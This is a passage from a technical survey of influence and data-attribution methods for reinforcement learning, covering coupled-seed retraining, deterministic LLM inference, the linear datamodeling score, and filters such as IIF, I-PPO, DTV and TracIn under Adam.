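Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced this use of Gumbel-max sampling to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. Its advantage is counterfactual stability, which roughly means that a sampled token stays the same if the change favours it over its alternatives. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, applied the idea to comparing language models. They emphasise that coupling changes only which outputs are paired, not each model's distribution of outputs. The choice between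 inverse-CDF and Gumbel-max sampling can therefore change the measured influence in a single pair of runs, but not the average over many pairs. Researchers who report the effect in a single run should say which sampler they used.

Often the original run is over and nobody saved its noise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a method for inferring noise values that could have produced an observed text and reusing them with an altered model. To apply this idea to the two-episode example, suppose we know only that the second choice was A. The draw could then have been anything below 0.622, and averaging over those draws gives an influence of 0.108.

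### How the coupling decays

Corvelo Benz and colleagues reached the same conclusions on standard benchmarks with up to 75% fewer samples when they used coupled generation. Their proofs that coupling reduces variance cover only single-token answers, and in the more general case they also require the two models to be similar. A policy and its copy trained without one episode are very similar at the start of the altered run, which favors coupling.

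Matched seeds work less well once two responses diverge. From the first different token onwards, the policies are continuing different texts, so the same noise no longer has the same effect. If one response has an extra word near the beginning, for example, the noise for position 50 applies to different parts of the two sentences. Even a small chance of divergence at each token adds up over a long response. Suppose the two policies pick the same token 99.9% of the time as long as their texts match. A response of 1,000 tokens then has a 37% chance of being identical under both policies, and in a batch of 64, about 40 responses would differ somewhere.

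These differences affect the rewards, the rewards affect the next update, and the policies move further apart. After enough rounds the two runs may share little more than their prompts, and the variance of their difference approaches what it would be for independent runs. Coupling is therefore most useful for measuring effects over a few rounds. Over more rounds the estimate is still correct on average, but it may need nearly as many runs as it would without coupling.

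### When the same seed gives a different run

Coupling also assumes that a program run twice with the same inputs and seed gives the same result, which language-model software usually doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces most of the variation to rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In the routines that run on a graphics processor, called kernels, the order depends partly on how many requests are being processed at once. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token probabilities depending on the other requests in its batch.

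The effect appears even when a model always picks its most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

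Removing an episode can change the batches. If the altered policy writes shorter answers, the software groups the remaining requests differently, and even a prompt on which the two policies agree can get a different response. A simple check is to run the normal training twice with the same seeds and no removal. Any difference between the two runs comes from the software and counts as noise in the measurement.

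The learning step must also be made deterministic, because some common routines for computing gradients add numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) combines batch-invariant sampling with deterministic trainer settings. With this setup, two GRPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves. The sampler adds Gumbel noise from a seeded hash function, which is close to what coupled retraining needs, provided that the noise depends on the seed and position and not on the text so far. Generation became about 34% slower on average, which is worth accepting if coupling reduces the number of runs needed by more than a quarter. This version did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. vLLM's *Reproducibility* documents nearly the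 same settings for another training system.

A related problem arises because reinforcement learning for language models normally uses one program to generate responses and another to train on them. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text, so the data come from a policy slightly different from the one being trained. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when the algorithm did not correct for this mismatch. The reward stayed stable with a correction, and also when the two programs matched bit for bit.

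vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports such a match for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which learned faster and reached a higher reward over 100 steps, although training took 2.4 times as long. Large models add a complication because the two programs may split them across processors in different ways. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* fixes the order of addition for one common way of splitting. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, extends this to others and reduces the overhead to 25% on a 35-billion-parameter model. Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps, which is not strong evidence against a benefit: the unstable run at Thinking Machines Lab had its large loss spike only around step 318.

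Coupled retraining requires the sampler and the trainer to each be reproducible, but they don't have to match each other. A mismatch that occurs identically in both runs is part of the training process under study. The mismatch matters more for attribution scores, because their formulas often assume that the policy being trained is exactly the one that generated the data.

### How well scores predict retraining on fixed data

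Experiments in supervised learning show how accurate attribution scores can be without sampling noise. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed single examples from one training step, replayed all later minibatches as recorded and measured the change in loss on a validation example. This is the replay counterfactual for a single use of an example. They compared the measured changes with attribution scores computed by propagating the removal's effect through every later update.

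The main avoidable error came from the optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and uses them to scale each parameter's step. A removed example therefore also affects later steps through these averages. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes this effect and computed the rank correlation of both formulas' scores with retraining:

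| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Same | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Using the correct optimiser helps in every row, but the learning rate matters just as much. The formulas treat each update as a linear function of the change in parameters. This is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. For examples used near the end, the AdamW scores ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested. Consistent with this, when Deng and colleagues used scores to select training data for a digit classifier, the best look-ahead was 5 steps at the highest learning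 rate and 25 at the lowest.

Their experiments cover only supervised training, and they leave reinforcement learning as an open question. The problems with the optimiser and with large steps should also arise in reinforcement learning, since they concern the updates themselves. Their finding that rounding and hardware differences contribute little error is less likely to hold there. In on-policy training, a rounding difference can change a sampled token and with it the rest of the episode, so it can alter the training data, which a fixed dataset rules out.

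### Removing subsets and the linear datamodeling score

When sampling noise hides the effects of single items, researchers can remove many at once. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests attribution scores this way. Liu and colleagues took it from Park and colleagues' work on fixed datasets. Draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, add up the influence scores $\tau(z)$ in each, and retrain without each subset. With $\bar f_{-S_j}$ for the average target value after retraining without $S_j$, the score is

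$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation of } \sum_{z \in S_j} \tau(z) \ \text{ with } \ f_{\text{full}} - \bar f_{-S_j}, \quad j = 1, \dots, m.$$

A score of 1 means the attribution method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Larger subsets make differences in effect easier to detect. If the items' effects vary independently, the true effects of random subsets of 100 items are spread about ten times as widely as those of single items, while the noise from retraining stays roughly the same.

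This assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of removing a subset is the sum of the effects of removing each item separately. The assumption fails in the two-episode example under replay, and it fails more severely when the policy learns the same thing from two episodes. A method that perfectly predicted the effect of removing each item alone could therefore still have an LDS below 1. The error from assuming additivity grows with the size of the subset, and Liu and colleagues removed 4,096 samples at a time over two training rounds. Under the settings they list, each round collects 4,096 records, so if a sample means a record, each subset was half of the data.

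The LDS also does not measure the size of effects, since multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. And random subsets all contain a similar mixture of good and bad episodes, whereas filtering removes the episodes with the worst scores. A method can rank random subsets well and still score those episodes inaccurately.

A low LDS can also come from noise in the retraining itself. Let $V$ be the variance of the true effects across subsets and $\sigma^2$ the variance between reruns of the same subset. With $R$ independent reruns per subset, even perfect scores would have an ordinary correlation with the measured effects of only about

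$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/R}}.$$

The noise ceiling is the highest LDS that even a perfect attribution method could expect to reach, given the noise in the reruns. If one rerun's noise has ten times the standard deviation of the true effects, the ceiling with 32 reruns per subset is about 0.49, so an LDS of 0.4 would be close to the best possible result. One can estimate the ceiling by splitting each subset's reruns into two halves and correlating the halves' averages across subsets. In this example the halves would correlate at about 0.14, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.49 for all 32 reruns.

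Liu and colleagues report the result for random scores on their 100 subsets but no ceiling, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their best LDS, about 0.2, and 1 comes from the attribution method. Using the same set of seeds for every subset would help here too. Noise that affects all the subsets equally does not change their ranking, so the ceiling would be lowered only by noise that differs between them.

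No published study appears to have validated attribution scores for language-model reinforcement learning by retraining with coupled seeds. Nautiyal's retraining confirmed that a planted set of responses caused a behaviour, but it did not test whether attribution scores predict the effects of removal, and no coupling of token sampling is mentioned in the method description. Liu and colleagues' language-model experiment tested whether filtering improves training, which could happen even if the scores estimated individual effects poorly. The software for a direct test has existed since LMSYS reported its two identical GRPO runs in 2025, but the test would still take considerable computation, since 100 subsets with 32 reruns each come to 3,200 training runs from a single starting point.

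## Influence scores within a single training round

Thousands of retraining runs are impractical for most projects, so researchers usually estimate influence from gradients. The easiest way to handle data that change during training is to look at one round at a time. Once a round's buffer is complete, the optimiser works through the same records until the next round begins. The dataset is fixed during that time, so TracIn applies as it does in supervised learning. Hu and colleagues build their framework on this fact, and in their conference slides they ask which experience is "most helpful or harmful" for the agent's current stage of training.

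### A local score for each record

Each record holds one step of an episode and has its own influence score. A 200-step episode supplies 200 records, some of which can have positive scores and others negative.

Hu and colleagues define two target functions. One serves to explain why the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

In Highway, a simulated driving task, influence scores were used to find which records led the policy to slow down behind another car. The kind of record with the highest scores changed during training.

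The other target concerns how well the policy does overall. Expected return would be the natural choice, but there is no fixed validation set to measure it on, and returns vary so much between episodes that the scores would be noisy. Hu and colleagues therefore use a substitute:

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat A_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The sum runs over $n$ records that a frozen reference policy collected, and $\hat A_i$ is the advantage estimate of record $i$. The target rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. The reference policy is the policy at the start of the round. It has just filled the buffer, so the buffer can supply the records.

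The score of record $z_i$ is a TracIn sum over the steps of the round that used it:

$$I_i = \sum_{j:\, z_i \in B_j} \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla L^{\text{PPO}}(\theta_j, z_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ are the parameters before step $j$ and $L^{\text{PPO}}$ is the clipped objective for this one record. The sum leaves out the learning rate, which doesn't affect the ranking as long as the rate is constant within the round.

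In most of the control experiments a round has 2,048 records, minibatches of 64 and ten passes over the buffer, which makes 320 steps. Evaluating gradients at all of them is expensive, so for filtering Hu and colleagues use only the parameters at the start of the round. This makes the return score very simple. At the start every probability ratio equals one, so there is no clipping, and record $i$ has the gradient $g_i = \hat A_i \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$. The gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$ is the average of these gradients over the buffer. The score is therefore

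$$I_i = g_i \cdot \bar g, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j.$$

A record's score is positive if its gradient points in the same general direction as the buffer's average gradient, and negative if it points the other way.

For example, suppose the one-parameter policy from the two-episode run is equally likely to choose actions A and B. The buffer holds four records of action A, and the critic has given three of them an advantage of +1 and the fourth −1. Their gradients are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with an average of 0.25. The first three records score 0.125 and the fourth −0.125. The sign of each score shows whether the record's gradient points in the same direction as the average, to which larger gradients contribute more. The record with the negative score is the faulty one if A really is the better action, but it is the only accurate one if the critic was wrong about the other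 three.

### What the most harmful records have in common

Hu and colleagues found that the records with the lowest return scores often had wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, these records included moves away from the goal with a positive advantage and moves towards it with a negative one. The pattern was the same in rounds 2, 5 and 10. In MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent sees only the area around it, they found records in which the agent moved away from the goal and still received a positive advantage.

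For FrozenLake, they checked this against a better, Monte Carlo estimate of the true advantage. They averaged the returns of many episodes run from the same state and action, then subtracted the average return from that state. A large share of the lowest-scoring records had an advantage with the opposite sign to the Monte Carlo estimate, and the errors were large. Over the whole buffer, records with lower scores tended to have a lower product of the two estimates, which is negative when their signs differ.

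This is good evidence that the scores measure something real, because they are computed without the Monte Carlo estimates. But it comes from a single small grid, where the policy visits the same few states repeatedly and other samples can easily outweigh most errors.

Hu and colleagues also tested the scores by applying one-round removal to a whole set of records. In each round they removed every record with a negative return score, trained again from the same starting parameters, and measured the difference in test return. The return mostly improved, whereas removing a similar number of random records mostly lowered it. They repeated the test on three seeds. One exception was round 9 in Highway, where ordinary PPO training was already getting worse and filtering reduced the return further.

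### Filtering in every round

Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) repeats this removal in every training round. The policy fills a buffer, and the program scores every record at the parameters from the start of the round. It then discards the lowest-scoring $p$ percent of the records with negative scores, and PPO trains on the rest. The resulting policy collects the next buffer. IIF needs no extra episodes, and it computes the dot products without storing a separate gradient for every record. In FrozenLake, scoring took about 0.1 seconds per round, while training on the smaller buffer saved 0.5 seconds.

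On six control tasks, IIF needed 20–67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance, and its final return was higher on almost all tasks. These results are averages over three seeds. Randomly filtering out a similar share of records did clearly worse than standard PPO, so the gain does not come simply from training on less data.

The reported gain probably overstates IIF's benefit somewhat, because Hu and colleagues tried several values of $p$ and reported the best for each task. The chosen values range from 6.25% in BipedalWalker to 50% in FrozenLake. In LunarLander, discarding an eighth of the negative records reduced the number of rounds needed by 28% on average, but discarding all of them reduced it by only 9%. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because influences are not additive.

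They then applied IIF to a language model, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, which they trained to produce less toxic text. The policy wrote 30-token continuations of short prompts, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The unit here is a whole response, and the target weights the log-probability of each response by the advantage at its last token, where the classifier's reward arrives. IIF dropped about half of every buffer, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds, including scoring. It also converged to a higher reward than PPO in about half as many rounds, so the total runtime fell by a factor of four. The results are again averages over three seeds, and the improvement carried over to a different set of prompts and a different classifier.

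The choice of target strongly affected the results in this experiment. With the original $f^{\text{return}}$, IIF improved faster than PPO at first but soon levelled off and ended no better. Hu and colleagues describe a random-filtering comparison only for the control tasks, so the evidence that the scores themselves caused the improvement is weaker for the language model.

### Scoring episodes against human-written solutions

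I-PPO takes its reference direction from outside the buffer. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* uses a validation set of questions with human-preferred solutions, including the reasoning steps. The program computes the gradient that would make these solutions more likely and takes its dot product with the PPO gradient of each episode. It drops the episodes with negative scores and gives each remaining episode the weight

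$$w_i = \frac{\text{Score}(z_i)}{\text{mean score of the remaining episodes}}.$$

If two episodes remain with scores of 3 and 1, their weights are 1.5 and 0.5.

The paper tested I-PPO on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. For LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the results in percent were:

| Measure | GRPO | PPO | I-PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct share of all responses | 51.07 ± 1.11 | 55.69 ± 0.45 | 68.26 ± 1.38 |
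| Most frequent answer correct | 67.52 ± 0.69 | 70.67 ± 0.19 | 74.83 ± 0.55 |
| At least one response correct | 87.36 ± 0.29 | 87.56 ± 0.83 | 90.35 ± 0.26 |

The gain of more than 12 points over PPO in the first row is large, but the standard errors come from running the trained model five times, so they measure variation in its answers to the test questions and not variation between training runs. The paper's claim of a significant improvement in 36 of 45 comparisons has the same limitation. On the smallest model, Rho-1B, I-PPO did better than both dropping a random half of the episodes and filtering by score without the weights.

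I-PPO also uses human-written solutions to guide every update, and the methods it is compared with don't have this information. A fairer comparison would give PPO the same solutions as additional training examples. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from picking the right episodes and how much from the extra supervision.

In the paper, GPT-4o also labeled the reasoning in episodes that reached the correct answer. For LLaMA-3-8B on mathematics, about 27% of those with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 11% of those with positive scores. The paper presents this as evidence that I-PPO detects unfaithful reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the reference solutions spell out their steps, so terse responses resemble them less. In one episode in the "shortcut" category, the model calculates that a shop with 14 cats and 3 dogs for every 2 cats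 has 21 dogs. The answer is correct and the reasoning is easy to follow, but I-PPO discarded the episode.

An outside reference also changes how the scores behave over time. In IIF, the average return score at the start of a round is $\bar g \cdot \bar g$, which cannot be negative, so IIF always keeps some records. In I-PPO, every episode can have a negative score, and training stops when that happens. On Rho-1B, negative scores became more common during training. The paper's explanation is that the model has less left to learn. It may also be that the policy finds its own way of reaching correct answers, and updates favouring it make the human wording less likely.

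### Scoring each unit against its own minibatch

Jia and colleagues want a filter that needs neither a validation set nor a separate target function. Their method, Dynamic Trajectory Valuation (DTV), works on whole stretches of an episode in PPO and on single responses in GRPO. For unit $j$ in a minibatch of $b$ units, the score is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i \cdot g_j = \underbrace{\frac{1}{b}\lVert g_j\rVert^2}_{\text{self-term}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\neq j} g_i \cdot g_j}_{\text{cross-term}}.$$

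Before each update, DTV drops the units with negative scores.

Jia and colleagues derive this from the influence function. They point out that the target's gradient and the inverse Hessian are the same for every training example, so only the example's own gradient distinguishes it. But the sign of the score also depends on the direction of the part that all examples share. To address this, they assume that most gradients in a minibatch together point in a useful direction. The resulting formula is the same as IIF's at the start of a round, except that it uses the minibatch instead of the whole buffer.

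The smaller batch makes the self-term important. A record in a buffer of 2,048 contributes 1/2,048 of the average it is scored against, while a response in a group of eight contributes 1/8. The self-term is never negative, so a large gradient can give a unit a high enough score to stay in the batch, which Jia and colleagues call self-protection. Suppose three units have the gradient (0.5, 0) and a fourth has (−0.5, 2). The fourth unit's first component has the opposite sign to the others', and their second components are zero, so its cross-term is negative, at −0.19. But its self-term is 1.06, which raises its score to 0.87 and keeps it in the batch.

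The leave-one-out form, DTV-Loo, compares each unit with the average of the others:

$$D_j^{\text{loo}} = \frac{1}{b-1}\sum_{i\neq j} g_i \cdot g_j.$$

In the example the fourth unit now scores −0.25 and drops out, while the other three stay.

On two MiniGrid tasks with five seeds, both forms of DTV learned faster than PPO. They also outperformed IIF on the harder task, in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. For GRPO, Jia and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K. In a second condition they reversed the ranking of the rewards in 20% of the groups. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard deviations over five seeds:

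| Method | Correct rewards | 20% of groups reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| GRPO | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 47.3 ± 0.9 |
| Drop a random 5% | 52.1 ± 3.4 | 41.0 ± 20.3 |
| Drop a random 10% | 45.1 ± 11.8 | 51.3 ± 4.3 |
| Drop the 10% with the lowest advantages | 49.7 ± 11.3 | 37.8 ± 19.8 |
| DTV | 54.8 ± 0.8 | 54.1 ± 1.4 |
| DTV-Loo | 54.2 ± 1.4 | 52.3 ± 1.0 |

Both forms of DTV outperformed GRPO by a wide margin and were far more stable than the simple filters. The two forms performed alike, which is unsurprising because the self-term made up most of the DTV score and the forms differed mainly on responses with cross-terms close to zero.

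On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, DTV-Loo raised the share of correct responses from 10.6% to 13.3%, while DTV lowered it to 9.2%. Jia and colleagues trained with each method only once because each run took more than 140 hours, so these differences may be due to chance.

### The buffer as its own validation set

In supervised learning, attribution methods usually compute the reference direction from clean, held-out data. IIF and DTV compute it from the same data they score, using the same faulty advantages, so if the critic is wrong, the reference direction is wrong too.

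Hu and colleagues reply that single records may be noisy but their average is reasonably reliable. If PPO's update on the whole buffer improves the policy, the average gradient must point in a useful direction, and removing records whose gradients oppose it strengthens the update. The results of the single-round removals mostly support this.

The reply is convincing when errors are scattered, because they cancel out when averaged. But one critic produces all the advantages, and it is likely to make the same mistake in similar states. In the four-record example, the vote gives the wrong result once three of the four advantages have the wrong sign. Round 9 in Highway is consistent with this, and Hu and colleagues accept that the scores can become unreliable when PPO fails to improve. This limits their use for diagnosis, since people most need to know which data are harmful when training is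 going badly.

I-PPO avoids the circularity, but it depends on the quality of the reference solutions, as its paper acknowledges. It also measures agreement with those solutions rather than contribution to reward.

### Agreement with the majority

A unit can disagree with the rest of its batch because it is misleading or because it contains something the others lack. The group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 shows how this can go wrong. Its advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar text, so suppose that the log-probability gradients of any two of them have the same positive dot product $c$. Advantages in a group sum to zero, which means that the other three always sum to $-\hat A_j$. The leave-one-out score is then

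$$D_j^{\text{loo}} = \frac{c\,\hat A_j \sum_{i \neq j}\hat A_i}{3} = -\frac{c\,\hat A_j^2}{3}.$$

This is $-c$ for the success and about $-0.11c$ for each failure. DTV-Loo would drop all four responses, and the only correct one has the lowest score. The original DTV would keep them all, because the self-term outweighs the cross-term. In practice, some pairs of responses overlap more than others, so DTV-Loo doesn't empty every group. But the calculation may help explain why DTV-Loo dropped many more responses than DTV on GSM8K.

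Jia and colleagues defend the majority assumption by arguing that most units in a batch should be beneficial if learning is effective. Their corrupted-reward experiment gives this only limited support, because most of the rewards were always correct. They reversed the rewards in 20% of the groups and chose not to try 40% because that would have distorted the learning signal too much. The key-and-door task is better evidence for DTV, which learned faster than PPO there even though rewards are rare. This may be partly because a rare success with a large advantage can outweigh many ordinary units in the average gradient.

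FastRL, a filter introduced in *Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), sorts the responses to a prompt by advantage and, among those with equal advantages, removes any whose wording is close to one it has already kept. Yang and colleagues found that responses with similar wording tend to have similar gradients, so FastRL tends to remove responses whose gradients agree with those of their neighbours, which DTV would keep. On a model that solves geometry problems with images, training was 2.14 times as fast as with GRPO. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 52.6%.

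The two results are compatible because a batch can contain both redundant and misleading responses. They also show that agreement with the average is a poor measure of a unit's value. If eight responses are nearly identical, each agrees with the average, but removing any one would change little.

### Better training as evidence for the scores

A filter can improve training even if its scores are poor estimates of influence. In FrozenLake, Hu and colleagues also tried discarding records whose advantage had the opposite sign to a Monte Carlo estimate. This rule uses no influence scores but did about as well as IIF. In MiniGrid, it did worse than standard PPO, perhaps because the policy visited each state too rarely for good Monte Carlo estimates. The influence scores were therefore more widely useful than the rule, but IIF's improvement in FrozenLake doesn't show that its scores were accurate.

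A gain over unfiltered training is weak evidence on its own that an influence-based filter works, because dropping responses at random can also raise the average. The comparison with random filtering matters more. In Jia and colleagues' experiment with correct rewards, dropping a random 5% of responses gave a higher average than GRPO, though with much more variation. Yang and colleagues found that dropping a random half of the responses raised average accuracy slightly, from 51.3% to 51.6%.

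Even that comparison does not rule out longer steps as an explanation. Removing records that oppose the average gradient makes the average larger. In the four-record example, it rises from 0.25 to 0.5. With minibatches of a fixed size, there are a quarter fewer steps but each is twice as long, so the parameter moves about 1.5 times as far. A higher learning rate might have a similar effect. Random filtering does not test for this because it leaves the average gradient about the same. Step length is unlikely to explain everything, since the detoxification experiment used the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient. Most of the control experiments used plain gradient descent, so a comparison with PPO at several learning rates would be informative there.

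The single-round removal test is the most direct evidence for the scores, because it measures the effect of removal instead of the outcome of a long training run. It shows that the records with negative scores, as a set, usually harmed that round's update, but not that the scores correctly rank records or estimate the size of their effects. A single-round LDS could test this by removing random subsets, retraining for that round and comparing the results with the summed scores. Data from later rounds would not matter, and each retraining run would take only as long as one round of updates.

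Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation", which they attribute partly to TracIn and mainly to the difficulty of tracing effects through policy-dependent data. Of the definitions of removal, their score is closest to one-round removal, but it only approximates that to first order. Removing an early use of a record changes every later step of the round, and the sum omits these changes. IIF's shortcut uses only the starting parameters. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but Hu and colleagues use it unchanged with Adam.

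A local score covers only one round, so it omits effects on later rounds. Some LunarLander samples helped only over several rounds, and a local score would count them as harmful. For this reason, a later filter called RINSE scores data over several rounds.

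## Adding up gradient scores over a whole run

The simplest way to extend a local score to a whole run is to compute it in every round against one fixed target, sum each episode's scores over all the gradient steps that used it, and rank all the episodes together by their totals. This is the original form of TracIn, applied to data the policy generated itself.

### Dividing up the change that happened

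Garima and colleagues derive TracIn from an idealised score that involves no approximation. If every update uses a single example, that example gets credit for the whole change in the target during the update. Over a run of $T$ updates, the credits add up to the total change:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[f(\theta_{t+1}) - f(\theta_t)\right] = f(\theta_T) - f(\theta_0).$$

This holds wherever the data come from, so it holds in on-policy training too. But it is only an accounting identity. It divides the change that occurred in this run among its episodes, and does not estimate how the run would have gone without one of them.

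In the two-episode run, choosing A twice raised $P(A)$ from 0.5 to 0.706. TracIn estimates each episode's share of that rise by multiplying the slope of $P(A)$ with respect to $\theta$ before the update by the change in $\theta$. The slope is $P(A)(1-P(A))$, so the estimates are 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the first episode and 0.235 × 0.378 = 0.089 for the second.

| Quantity | First episode | Second episode | Sum |
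|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual change during its update | 0.122 | 0.084 | 0.206 |
| TracIn | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.214 |
| Removal, later episodes as recorded | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.168 |
| Removal, later episodes generated anew, same draws | 0.206 | 0.084 | 0.290 |
| Removal, later episodes generated anew, averaged | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.197 |

The TracIn scores add up to slightly more than the total because the curve flattens during each step. All the definitions of removal give the same result for the second episode, since nothing comes after it. The first episode's TracIn score is close to the one-round effect of 0.122. It is higher than the replay effect but much lower than the re-simulated effect with the same draws, so no single correction could fix both errors.

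TracIn's division also depends on the order of the episodes. It gives the first episode more because the policy had more to learn when that episode arrived. The Shapley value under replay splits the same 0.206 equally, giving each episode 0.103, because the two episodes are identical and swapping them changes nothing.

That is better suited to answering historical questions, such as which rounds raised the probability of a behaviour, than to deciding what to remove. Duplicate examples are also a more common problem here, because a policy that starts to succeed produces many similar successes.

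Liu and colleagues tested TracIn against retraining over two rounds, sampling new episodes for the second. Its LDS was 0.055 ± 0.102 on Ant and 0.138 ± 0.037 on HalfCheetah, two simulated-robot tasks, compared with −0.031 and −0.063 for random scores. TracIn was hardly distinguishable from chance on Ant. Their own estimator, which follows each effect through later updates, scored about 0.19 and 0.22. Noise in the retraining lowers every method's score alike, so TracIn's lower scores are evidence of a real weakness. Hu and colleagues would expect the gap to grow over more rounds, but there seems to be no comparable test on a long run.

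### Sparse checkpoints and clipping

The checkpoint version of TracIn, TracInCP, scores every example at every saved checkpoint, whether or not training used the example near that point.

In on-policy training, this counts episodes too often. Suppose we save the policy after each of the two episodes. TracInCP scores both episodes at both checkpoints, and each gets 0.150 because both are rewarded choices of A. Their total of 0.299 exceeds the rise of 0.206 because training used each episode only once. Scoring each episode only at the checkpoint closest to its own round would avoid the double counting.

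In supervised learning, there is a good argument for ignoring when an example was used. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that TracIn can give two identical examples very different scores because they were in different batches. The order comes from a random shuffle, so averaging over checkpoints removes an effect of chance.

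The order of rounds in on-policy training matters because each round's episodes come from the current policy, and their advantages compare them with that policy. A response that was better than average at round 10 may be worse than average by round 500, but TracInCP would still score it with its old positive advantage. Garima and colleagues offer a second interpretation that fits this case better, in which the checkpoint score approximates the influence an example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. For an old episode, that means training on stale data, which on-policy methods avoid.

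Using more checkpoints improves the scores, and it also matters which part of training they come from. On a digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training gave scores closer to full TracIn than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. They recommend sampling checkpoints more often while the loss is falling quickly. For a policy, the equivalent would be to save checkpoints more often while the behaviour of interest is changing.

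PPO's clipping adds another error, because a record can stop contributing partway through a round. Scoring that record at a checkpoint from the end of the round gives zero, even though the record contributed to earlier updates. Scoring it at a checkpoint from the start gives its full gradient, and multiplying that by the number of passes over the buffer overstates its contribution.

Using checkpoints from much later rounds makes this worse. The clipped objective has no gradient for a good action that has become much more likely since collection, but it still has one for a good action that has become less likely. The scores would therefore leave out effects on the policy that lasted and include those that were later reversed. Clipping doesn't cause this problem when GRPO makes a single update per round and each episode is scored at the parameters that generated it.

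### Adam in place of gradient descent

TracIn's dot product assumes that an update moves the parameters along the gradient. Adam moves them along

$$\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},$$

where $m_t$ and $v_t$ are its running averages of past gradients and their squares. Because the division is separate for each parameter, a parameter with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients.

Adam's rescaling can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose an episode's gradient is (1, 0.01), the two parameters' typical gradient sizes are also 1 and 0.01, and the target's gradient is (−0.1, 1). The plain dot product is −0.1 + 0.01 = −0.09, so TracIn scores the episode as harmful. Adam divides each component by its typical size, which turns the episode's gradient into (1, 1) and the dot product into 0.9.

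The running average $m_t$ also spreads an episode's effect over time. With Adam's usual setting, the current gradient supplies 10% of $m_t$, and the rest comes from earlier steps. If GRPO makes one update per round, most of each update's direction comes from episodes in previous rounds. TracIn scores the current episodes as if their gradients took full effect at once. The error is small if the target's gradient changes little over the next twenty or so updates, because the delayed parts add up to nearly the full weight.

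*LESS* (2024), a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, adapts TracIn to Adam. According to *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), LESS replaces the candidate's gradient with the update Adam would make from it, using the running averages saved with each checkpoint, and then compares this update with the target's gradient. *OptiSelect* (2026) reports that, for models trained with Adam, the adapted scores consistently selected better data than the plain ones.

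Deng and colleagues measured the same mismatch in formulas that also follow an effect through later updates. On a small digit classifier, the mismatch made up a larger share of the error at low learning rates and for examples used near the end of training. Reinforcement learning on language models typically uses low learning rates, so the correction is probably worthwhile there. It requires saving Adam's running averages, which take twice as much space as the parameters.

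### Gradient size and GAS

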